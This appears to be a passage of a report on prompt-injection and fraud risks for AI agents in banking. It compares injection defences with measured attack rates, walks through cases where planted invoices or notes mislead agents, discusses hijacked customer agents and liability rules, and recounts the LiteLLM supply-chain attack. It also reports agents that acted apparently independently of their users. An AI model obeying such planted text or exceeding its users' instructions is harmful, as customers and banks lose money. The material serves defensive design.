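| DataFilter | Uses a second language model to remove instructions | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier suspects | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| DRIFT | Plans tool calls in advance and strips conflicting instructions | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
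| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that come from outside text | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |
| CaMeL | Plans without reading outside text and tracks every value | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

PIGuard appears to stop the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack beat it 56.3% of the time on the banking tasks. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The planted text looked like a billing notice with a new payee account, and no sentence in it read as an instruction to the agent. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

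A low attack success rate may also be due more to the model than to the defence. The adaptive attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.8% of the time, even with no defence.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a better filter, which judges each sentence against the user's request and the surrounding text. On GPT-4o-mini, it limited the adaptive attack's success rate to 8.0% and added almost no running time, but lowered task completion from 65.8% to 57.6%. Training it on paraphrased attacks improved it further and barely reduced task completion on banking tasks. However, the filter can only keep or delete whole sentences, so when a useful sentence contains a malicious instruction, the filter must either let the instruction through or delete the useful part too.

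A bank can tell when a filter is too strict, because fields arrive with gaps and cases stay unfinished, but nothing in the filter's output shows when it has missed planted text. Filters are worth having as an inexpensive outer layer, but a filter should not be the only safeguard against text in a payment reference causing a payment to be released.

### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system whose security does not depend on a model recognising an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes its parts. Suppose an analyst asks CaMeL to compare an uploaded invoice with a held payment and email any questions to the supplier.

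1. A planner, which is a language model that sees the analyst's request but never the invoice, writes a short program. The program fetches the payment and the invoice, extracts the supplier's details, compares them and sends an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a restricted reader, a second language model without tools. The reader returns the value, and the interpreter stores it as a variable.
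4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Hidden text in the invoice with instructions to release the payment may mislead the reader, but the reader has no tools and cannot add a step to the program. The attacker might instead get the reader to return a false email address for the supplier. CaMeL tags that address as coming from the invoice, and if the bank's policy allows emails only to addresses in its own records, the interpreter denies the call. Willison's earlier dual-model pattern (2023) had a planner and a restricted reader but no tags, so the false address could have reached the email tool.

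That policy would also block the supplier's genuine address, because it came from the same invoice. The analyst would then have to confirm the address or look it up elsewhere. Blocks like this reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes.

Ma and colleagues paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacker goals. None of the 144 pairings produced a successful attack on any of the five models, whether the attack was fixed or adaptive. The highest attack success rate across all three sets of tasks was 1.8%.

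Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs comparably to an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found a large drop on every model they tested. For example, the share of tasks completed fell from 77.2% to 52.6% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They did not run CaMeL on a second, more open-ended benchmark, where another team had found that it completed no tasks.

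The type of task probably explains much of the difference. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before anything reads the data, which works if the request settles the steps in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 could not support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. A complex fraud investigation is such a task, but a first review of a payment alert need not be, because the bank can make the same lookups for every alert. The bank's developers could write the program for that review once by hand and drop the planner, while keeping the restricted reader and the tags. That should avoid much of the lost work, although these studies did not test it.

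*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three remaining gaps: trust in the first request, manipulated output and side channels. The first could easily arise at a bank if an analyst pastes a customer's email into a request, giving the planner untrusted text. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for instance through whether a step runs. CaMeL's ordinary failures are at least easy to see, since they appear as denied calls and unfinished tasks.

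### When the planted text is a false statement

Separating instructions from data limits what planted text can make an agent do, but the agent can still act on false information in that text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 90 cases in which planted text changes the outcome of the task the agent is already doing. In one, a user asks the agent to settle a refund using the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise the refund to $1,074.99, and the agent settles the refund for the higher amount.

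The researchers count text as an injection, however it is worded, if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. For example, a buyer may state why they want a refund, but may not set the refund policy.

Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models. DRIFT's filter cut the attack success rate to 2.4% for text that gave the agent a new goal, but text that misstated the facts of the case still worked 12.1% of the time. CaMeL cut the overall attack success rate to 1.3%, but completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agents.

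A bank should decide in advance which source its agent may rely on to answer each question. A payment reference shows only what the payer typed. The bank's own log of app confirmations is the only source that can show somebody confirmed the payment in the app, though it can't show who was holding the phone.

Some questions have no such record. If an agent has to judge whether an invoice looks genuine or a customer's story makes sense, the document is the evidence, and a well-made forgery can mislead the agent as easily as a person. No arrangement of planners and readers removes that risk, so the bank should not let the agent's opinion on such questions decide a payment.

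### Tools and the checks before they run

An agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences on an agent running GPT-4o. When a model chose the relevant tools from the task description before the agent started, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, slightly more than without the defence. With a classifier, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks.

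A bank can choose the agent's tools itself because it knows the job. An agent that reviews alerts needs to read one case's records and return a result, but it doesn't need to send email, edit payees or search other customers' accounts. If the agent has too few tools, it returns incomplete cases, which analysts soon notice.

The remaining tools can still do harm if planted text changes the values the agent passes to them, so the bank needs code that checks each tool call before the call runs. The code can confirm that the alert number belongs to the assigned case, that the amount matches the original record, and that no rule on the risk score forbids the action.

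In Zhang and colleagues' test, Progent's policy checks and DRIFT's plan checks blocked only 0% to 9.7% of the harmful calls, because the calls used the right tool with a wrong value. Every block came from a check on values rather than on the agent's choice of tool. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with Progent and 17.0% without it. Progent did far better in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time and a standard attack 4.2%. This is probably because attackers in such tests usually want an action that the user's task doesn't call for, which a policy on tools can catch.

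Checking where a value came from gives more protection. ROPE blocks a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, if it comes from untrusted content rather than the user. On Ma and colleagues' banking tasks with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped every attack, and task completion fell only from 56.3% to 50.0%.

A comparison in ordinary code adds almost no delay. Defences that consult another language model are slower. Task Shield, which has a model judge whether each action serves the user's task, took 3.1 times as long as an undefended agent in Wang and colleagues' tests. Progent and DRIFT also use language models, to write or update their rules. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the simpler of two benchmarks, Progent took on average 2.1 times as long as the undefended agent, and DRIFT took 1.5 times as long.

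Handwritten rules avoid that delay but need maintenance. The agent should not be able to use a new tool until somebody has written a rule for it. A steady trickle of refused calls suggests that a rule is too strict, and a burst involving one merchant's records suggests an attack. Refusals won't reveal a false value that satisfies every rule.

### What a person should approve

The bank should require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a held payment, changing the phone number that receives security codes or lifting a block on an account. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares guardrails with fixed policy checks, human approval and the tracking of untrusted data. Its simulated attackers could make up to 25 attempts per campaign, and it rated the worst action in each campaign from 0 to 10 for harm. The average was 6.69 both with no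 defence and with guardrails alone. A list of permitted tools lowered it only to 5.54. The strongest set of fixed controls lowered it to 0.23, or to 0.69 when the attacker controlled the model. The simulation assumed that guardrails weaken with each attempt, which partly explains their poor result.

Human approval has its own weaknesses. Ten of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' review rely on people, and the researchers leave open how willing and able people are to do this work. Time is also a limit, because if the hypothetical bank's staff spent three minutes on each of the 5,000 payments it blocks a day, they would need 250 hours daily.

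Human approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may be relying on the fraudster's text without knowing it. The approval screen should therefore show the original records, with text from outsiders clearly marked. If reviewers accept nearly everything within a few seconds, approval has probably stopped working.

### What to log and watch

An agent's explanation is not a reliable record of an attack. Zhang and colleagues used a model to label how agents responded after seeing planted text. The model GLM-5 showed no visible reaction in 61.5% of undefended runs, so someone reading its output would often not know the text was there. When agents did resist, they were most likely to point out manipulation if the text gave them a new goal, and least likely if it misstated a fact or the meaning of a record.

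The log should contain the exact text that entered the agent's context, the source of each field, the model version, every tool call the agent proposed and every call the code refused. Analysts can then search for closed alerts that cite an untrusted field, or for the same phrase in unrelated cases. Logging does not stop an attack by itself, and it creates another store of personal data that the bank has to protect. If the bank logs too little, it may not find out until an investigator fails to reconstruct a case.

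### Citations and counterfactual checks

In the alert-triage study, every retrieved record has an identifier, and the model must cite identifiers for its claims and list any missing or contradictory evidence. A separate check confirms that the cited records exist and that amounts and dates match, and sends errors back for correction. Counterfactual checks then change or remove an important fact and run the case again. If the agent's stated reasons are its real ones, its recommendation should change accordingly.

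The researchers used synthetic data, mainly a set of 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions modelled on confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. The table gives their results in percent.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence and required citations | With counterfactual checks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 31 | 49 | 53 |
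| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60 | 73 | 75 |
| Citations that pointed to a real record | 62 | 96 | 98 |
| Claims that the cited record supported | 54 | 83 | 88 |
| Correct response when a key record was removed | 39 | 57 | 76 |
| Wrong numbers or dates | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Invented policies | 14 | 5 | 2 |

The improvement in evidence quality is large, and an auditor would value it, but the study did not test attacks. Its closest test used mildly conflicting or incomplete information. A citation check would accept a false confirmation in a payment reference, because the record exists and contains the words the agent cites.

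A more promising defence is to test whether removing evidence changes the decision. A bank could run each case twice, with and without the untrusted fields, and send it to a person if including them changes the decision from "escalate" to "close". Some honest customers' explanations would also trigger a review, and the second run takes time and costs money. The researchers suggest keeping their full process for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts because it calls the model repeatedly.

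### An alert-closing agent, redesigned

In the earlier example, a held payment of 4,800 euros scores 82 and has a fake note saying the customer has confirmed the payment and the alert is a duplicate. In the original design, one agent reads everything, writes an explanation and can both close the alert and release the payment.

In the redesign, a fixed program fetches the same records for every alert: the score, the payment, recent account activity, login and device history, and app confirmations. A reader without tools examines the payment reference and any messages. It can only answer set questions with yes or no, such as whether the text claims that the customer confirmed the payment. The agent receives the answers, labelled as claims by outsiders.

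The agent returns one reason code from a short list and the identifiers of the records that support it. It may also propose a new risk rating, but the code keeps whichever is higher:

final rating = max(current rating, proposed rating)

If the current rating is 82, a proposal of 20 from the agent leaves it unchanged, while a proposal of 95 raises it to 95. The code closes an alert by itself only if it finds another open alert for the same payment. Every other alert goes to a person, who releases payments through a separate system that the agent cannot access.

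| Result of the planted note | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes that the alert is a duplicate | It closes the alert | The code finds no second alert and sends the case to a person |
| The agent believes that the customer confirmed | It releases the payment | The code finds no confirmation in the app's log, and the payment stays on hold |
| The agent lowers the risk rating | The lower rating stands | The rating stays at 82 |
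| The agent writes a persuasive explanation | The explanation goes into the case file | The agent has no field to write it in |

The false note can even help the bank, because a claim of confirmation with no matching record is a good reason to look harder.

The safer agent leaves more work for staff. Suppose the original agent handled 3,000 of the 5,000 daily alerts unaided and the new one closes only 500 duplicates. Staff then have to review 2,500 more alerts a day, which takes 125 hours at three minutes each and costs 5,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. With the original agent, the bank would lose about as much to one wrongly released payment of 4,800 euros a day if planted text worked 2% of the time, as in the earlier example. Fraudsters would also send more payments once they found that the method worked. The bank can reduce the cost of review by adding reason codes that its software can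 verify from the bank's own records.

An injection can still stop the agent from raising a rating it would otherwise have raised. The bank is then no worse off than with no agent, as long as the original score was right. If someone has corrupted the score at the supplier, the payment may never trigger an alert, and the one-way rule then gives no protection.

A fooled agent can also mislead the reviewer without writing any explanation. It might choose a mild reason code and cite five genuine payments to the customer's landlord while omitting the login from a new device. Every citation would pass the checks. The review screen should therefore show the same basic records for every case, whatever the agent cites, and the bank could hide the agent's reason code until the reviewer has formed a view. Both measures make reviews slower.

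False alarms are harder to prevent, because the redesign lets the agent raise ratings. Someone could plant alarming text to delay a chosen merchant's payments or to fill the review queue. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences protected a system's availability. If staff work through alerts in order of rating, a fraudster could raise the ratings of several hundred harmless ones and push the real fraud down the list. A daily cap on raised ratings would not help much, since the fraudster could use it up on harmless alerts first. It is safer to order alerts by the original score and the amount, treat the agent's rating as a note to the reviewer, and investigate when reviewers start overturning many more of its increases than usual.

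## When the customer's own AI agent has been hijacked

A bank can secure its own agent and still receive fraudulent requests from a customer's agent. More people now let AI agents shop, manage subscriptions or pay bills for them, though the volumes are still small. The British retailer John Lewis told Reuters that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches in September 2026, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

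*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that directs the agent to new bank details. The agent treats the text as an instruction and pays, without the owner clicking on or approving anything.

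Better login checks would not have stopped this payment. They establish whether a request comes from the customer or someone the customer has authorized, and this one came from the customer's own agent. This differs from password theft, where the wrong party has access. It also differs from an ordinary scam, where the fraudster deceives the account holder and the bank can at least show a warning on the payment screen. Here the fraudster has deceived the software that reads the warning.

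The most important information the bank lacks is what the customer asked for. A panel discussed this problem at a banking conference in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

### Which fraud signals still work

Banks' fraud models were trained on human behaviour, and many of them use behavioural biometrics, meaning the way a customer types, touches the screen and moves through the app. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that these signals exist only while a person is handling a device, so they disappear when an agent connects through an API. Speed also stops being a useful sign of fraud, because an authorised agent can make hundreds of payments in a few seconds, which no person could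 do.

| Signal | Fraudster with a stolen password | Customer's own agent after a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Device and location | Often unfamiliar | The same as in the agent's honest sessions |
| Typing, touch and navigation | Unlike the customer's | Absent or machine-like, as in honest sessions |
| Speed | A burst of payments is suspicious | A burst may be normal |
| Payee | Usually new to the account | Usually new to the account |
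| Amount | Often unusual | Ordinary, if the attacker can guess the agent's limit |
| Receiving account | Often recently opened, or paid by many strangers | The same |

The payee is the most useful signal left. RUSI's fake invoice names a familiar supplier but gives an account that the business has never paid, and the bank can see this mismatch without knowing anything about the agent. The amount is less useful because £950 is ordinary for an invoice. Account history becomes more useful as the fraud continues, because several £950 payments to one new account in a week would be unusual.

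FICO adds that banks have no baseline for normal agent behaviour, and that the data behind today's models contains no agents. FICO sells a product for this problem, but the gap is real. A bank that treats machine-like behaviour as a sign of fraud will block legitimate agents. If it retrains its model to tolerate such behaviour, it will be less likely to catch criminals' software. Labelling agent sessions and modelling them separately would avoid some of these errors, and the payments of an agent that pays the same 12 suppliers every month may be easier to predict than its owner's.

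### The banks' warning and the agents already inside

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said that customers were keen to enable AI shopping agents, but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They warned of agents that ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and of agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction.

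Darth Sahara (2026), in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, a Russian summary of the paper, adds that criminals may take over or impersonate both agents and merchants. The banks also expect more disputed payments. Their five principles for developers are transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between platforms. The banks have a stake in this, since firmer duties for AI companies would probably reduce the banks' share of the losses.

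A month later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. "Unauthorised" here generally means that the bank had not approved the agent, although the customer usually had and had shared a username and password with it, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had also phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer was directing an agent's activity, and one executive said it was difficult to tell an authorised agent from one that had gained access by itself.

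Mills's article establishes that the conditions for theft through a hijacked agent exist at large banks, because agents the banks have not vetted are operating with full customer credentials. It describes no such theft. Mills relies mostly on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

### Blocking agents or identifying them

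Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them, according to Mills. Blocking is quick and needs no cooperation from AI companies, but it works best on agents that are easy to recognise. An agent that operates the customer's browser on the customer's own computer is much harder to spot, so a strict ban may mainly stop agents that operate openly. Several executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that banks will have to find a compromise.

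Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. The agent can then see balances and transactions but cannot pay anyone, as with budgeting apps such as Quicken. This prevents the direct theft in RUSI's example, unless the customer also gives the agent the full password. A hijacked read-only agent can still leak the customer's financial history or use it to write the customer a convincing false payment request.

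Identification lets a bank or merchant recognise particular agents. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a vetting process for AI companies, called Know Your Agent, and a Trusted Agent Protocol built on HTTP Message Signatures, a web standard for signing requests. The agent signs parts of its request with a private key, and the merchant checks the signature with the matching public key. Visa also issues card tokens that work only for a specified agent, so a criminal who copies a token cannot use it elsewhere.

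Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). About two dozen firms also formed an alliance in August to standardise how agents obtain authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). An opinion article in American Banker argues that identity checks are still falling behind, because companies are enabling agents to pay faster than they are agreeing on how to identify them.

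Identifying agents lets a bank block impostors and cut off an agent with a known flaw. It does not stop a hijacked agent, which still holds its genuine key and signs the fraudulent request correctly.

### Limiting what the agent may pay

A bank can reduce the damage by giving the agent its own access with its own limits, instead of letting it use the customer's password. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. At the second, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and a person approves exceptions. At the third, it acts on its own within a policy that people review periodically. At the highest, people set only its goals and constraints. If the agent uses the customer's password, the bank can't hold it to any of these levels,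 because it can do whatever the customer can do online.

How much an attacker can steal depends on the type of limit. The business in RUSI's example has a ceiling of £1,000 per invoice, but ten fake invoices for £950 would cost it £9,500. A weekly limit of £2,000 would let only two of those invoices through, for a loss of £1,900 a week. If the agent could pay only accounts that the owner had already approved, the fake invoices would not be paid. The owner would then have to approve each new supplier and each change of bank details, and the agent must not be able to edit the approved list.

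### A signed mandate, step by step

A mandate is a signed record of what the customer has allowed. Google published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In its first version, a purchase with the customer present works as follows.

1. The customer asks the agent for running shoes, and the agent finds a pair at an online shop.
2. The shop prepares a cart mandate with the items, the total, the shop's name and an expiry time, and signs it.
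3. The customer's device displays the cart. If the customer approves, the device signs with a key that the agent does not hold. The signature covers both the cart and the payment details, so a change to either makes it invalid.
4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the customer's bank. It shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
5. The bank decides whether to approve the payment, and can still ask the customer for a step-up.

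A hijacked agent cannot change the payee or the amount after the customer has signed, but before that it can still choose a dishonest shop and strongly recommend it.

The protection is weaker when the customer is absent. The customer then signs an intent mandate in advance, which contains a description in ordinary language, an expiry time and, optionally, lists of permitted shops and products. Suppose the description asks for running shoes for up to 120 euros, from any shop, within a week. Text planted on a web page sends the agent to a fake shop that charges 119 euros and delivers nothing. The purchase fits the mandate and every signature is valid. Ordinary code can check a list of shops or a date, but checking whether a cart fits a free-text description may require another language model, which planted text could also mislead.

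Fake shops already reach shoppers through AI. After the footwear brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, fraudsters set up copies of its closed website. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shopping queries, according to RUSI. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, argues that most major protocols do far more to establish trust in the buyer than in the seller. PayPal, for instance, automatically enrolled millions of existing merchants for sales through AI services and used their membership of its platform as a proxy for legitimacy.

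AP2 has other gaps. An agent that types card details into an ordinary web form bypasses it. The first version covered only payments that a merchant collects, such as card payments, so it would not cover the bank transfer RUSI describes. According to Mao and colleagues, AP2 was a research proposal in early 2026, with no widely adopted reference implementation. They rated the Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, as the most mature of the protocols they compared. Work on AP2 has continued, and the newsletter Trusted Agents reports an open-source release that combines it with Mastercard's Agent Pay, with Adyen, Fiserv, Worldpay, Checkout.com and IBM as integration partners.

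### Confirmation that the agent cannot give

The remaining defence is to ask the customer to confirm the payment through a channel the agent does not control. A code sent by text message or email fails if the agent can read the customer's messages, and many people give agents access to their email because invoices arrive there. A fingerprint or face scan in the bank's app is much harder for an agent to supply. For most online payments, the EU's second Payment Services Directive already requires authentication tied to a specific amount and payee, and the customer must be able to see both.

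A fingerprint proves that a person was there, but that person may not have understood the request. The owner in RUSI's example is expecting an invoice from that supplier, and a hijacked agent could tell the owner beforehand that the bank will ask for approval. The confirmation screen therefore needs to display something the agent did not write. A warning such as "You have never paid this account, although you have paid this supplier 14 times" is more useful than the supplier's name and an amount.

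If the bank asked for confirmation too often, the owner would soon approve payments without reading the requests. When a business pays 40 invoices a month and two involve a new account, the bank can ask about only those two.

For bank transfers, a sensible setup gives the agent its own credentials, a weekly limit and a fixed list of payees, and requires the customer to confirm any other payee in the bank's app. A hijacked agent could still pay a genuine supplier too early, twice or too much, but the money would go to a known business that can return it. Card purchases are harder to protect because people want shopping agents to find shops they have never used.

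### What the payment rules say about the loss

British rules offer two routes to a refund, and RUSI finds that a payment by a deceived agent does not fit either well. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, banks must promptly refund unauthorised payments. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, which the payer can do in advance. A bank can argue that the business authorised the agent's payment when it gave the agent power to settle invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay a supplier does not extend to an account named in hidden text. It helps the owner that, under the regulations, a bank's record that someone used the correct payment procedure does not necessarily prove consent.

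The other route is the mandatory refund for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer. It has covered consumers, charities and very small businesses since October 2024. At launch, the limit was £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rules require the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and do not settle whether this includes deceiving a consumer's software. The customer could argue that deceiving their agent is a way of deceiving them, as deceiving their bookkeeper would be.

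In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive contains the same test of consent but provides no general refund for people whom a fraudster persuades to pay. In November 2025, negotiators agreed on a new regulation that would provide refunds for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but not for those deceived by a false supplier invoice. The agreement also makes online platforms liable to banks in some cases where the platform knew of fraudulent content and left it up. Lawmakers could extend this liability to AI companies.

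Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer from a US consumer's account is unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gains nothing from it. But if the consumer gave another person the card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if the person exceeded their instructions. A bank can say that this exception covers a customer who gave an AI company a password. The customer can answer that the fraudster started the transfer, and that nobody gave the fraudster anything. The exception is harder to apply if the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because a "person" under Regulation E is a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so RUSI's business could not use it.

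Banks have started to address the question in their terms. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that major US banks were warning customers about losses caused by agents, and *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, names Citi, PNC and Citizens. Such terms have limited force for consumers because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let them sign away its protections, so a clause cannot make a consumer pay more than the legal limits for an unauthorised transfer. A clause could still matter if it helps a bank argue that the transfer was authorised.

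PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described reports on 7 December that regulators are scrutinizing how banks handle AI agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* summarizes the views of financial services lawyers, who expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

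### Who should pay

The case for making the customer bear the loss is that the customer chose the agent, decided how much it could spend and enjoys the convenience. The customer may also have broken the bank's rules by sharing a password. If somebody else always paid, customers would have less reason to set sensible limits. But the customer cannot inspect the model or see the hidden text, and may have no safer option if the bank's only way to give an agent access is through the customer's full password.

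Banks are better placed to stop the payment. They know whether the payee is new, can delay a transfer, and can absorb a loss that would ruin a small business. The receiving bank also opened the account the fraudster used. But the customer's bank didn't choose the agent, cannot read its instructions, and may have tried to block it. A duty to refund every such loss would push banks towards blocking all agents.

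The agent's provider has the most control over whether planted text works, because it chooses the model, the safeguards and the tools. It can also see the text that hijacked the agent. Making providers pay for the losses would reward the ones whose agents are hardest to hijack. Collecting the money would be difficult, because a provider may have no contract with the bank, and an open-source agent may have no company behind it.

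For consumers and very small businesses, the most workable arrangement is probably for the bank to refund the customer quickly, then recover some or all of the money from the agent's provider if the agent is registered. Customers would bear more of the loss if they had ignored a safer form of access and handed over a password. No jurisdiction discussed here has adopted such a rule for agents.

A signed mandate would give the customer strong evidence that they did not consent to a payment outside its terms. But it would also support the bank's case that the customer consented to any payment within those terms, even if the agent was following a fraudster. A customer who signs a broad mandate may therefore find it harder to get a refund than one who signed nothing.

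How the loss is divided also depends on evidence. The six banks want each AI purchase to carry an auditable record of the customer's request, the authority granted and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In RUSI's example, that record would need to include the invoice with its hidden text and the point at which the agent switched accounts. The agent's provider is likely to hold those details and would have a financial interest in the outcome of the dispute.

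## How an outside scoring service can be compromised

Limiting what a bank's agent can do does not protect against a risk score that is already false. Most ways of producing a false score require an attacker to break into a company or corrupt its software. But if the vendor uses a language model that reads text a fraudster wrote, the fraudster can cause a false score through that text, without a break-in.

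### Stolen keys and vendor accounts

A scoring API identifies each client by a secret key. Someone who steals a bank's key can send requests in the bank's name, but cannot change the scores on the bank's real payments. The key is mainly useful for testing a planned payment with different devices, amounts and email addresses until one version scores low. The fraudster can then attempt the real payment in that form. On some services, the key also gives access to personal data or lets its holder file fraud reports.

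The vendor's usage records would include requests that the bank's servers never sent. But at the hypothetical bank with 1,000,000 payments a day, 200 test requests would add only 0.02% to the total, which is too little to notice on a bill. To find them, the bank would have to match individual requests against its own log.

An attacker can do more with a login to the vendor's dashboard, because clients can often change thresholds there or list customers whose payments should always pass. If the attacker raises the blocking threshold from 75 to 95, payments that score between those numbers go through without any change to the scores. The bank would probably notice the jump in approvals, but it would be much less likely to notice one extra email address on the list of trusted customers unless somebody reviews every change to the settings.

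Thieves readily use stolen keys. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked a key to OpenAI's models, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. The strangers wanted free computing, not fraud scores, but a bank's scoring key can leak in the same ways.

### A poisoned package: LiteLLM in March 2026

Programmers build most software from packages downloaded from public registries, so an attacker who corrupts one popular package can get code into thousands of firms. LiteLLM, one such popular package, gives a program a single interface to language models from many companies. A firm can also run it as a gateway that relays requests to those models. A bank could use LiteLLM to connect a fraud agent to a model, and a scoring vendor could use it inside its service.

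The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many developers run automatically on new code. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a configuration mistake in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish malicious releases of Trivy. These stole secrets from the machines that ran them but still ran the normal security scan, so users saw the output they expected.

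LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner as part of its release process. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describes three weaknesses that let a malicious version of Trivy compromise a LiteLLM release. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one known version. All the steps of the release process shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so the malicious scanner could read them.

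On 24 March the attackers used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and added a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

Both versions were built to steal credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and secrets stored in program settings. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware also looked for cryptocurrency wallets and, where it could, tried to install a lasting back door on every machine in a cluster.

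FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the attack because the malware had a bug. Without it, the theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer. An engineer's account, *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, describes how a coding tool on the engineer's computer started an old helper program, which automatically downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM. Each copy of the malware started another, until about 11,000 processes were running and the computer froze. After a forced restart, the engineer used an AI coding assistant to trace the cause, then alerted PyPI and LiteLLM.

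Reports disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI imposed the quarantine, and its figure better fits the timing of the discovery. According to FutureSearch's timeline, the engineer restarted the frozen computer at 11:09. A 40-minute window would have closed ten minutes later, well before PyPI received its first user report at about noon. FutureSearch's count of 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes probably covers only the early part of the attack.

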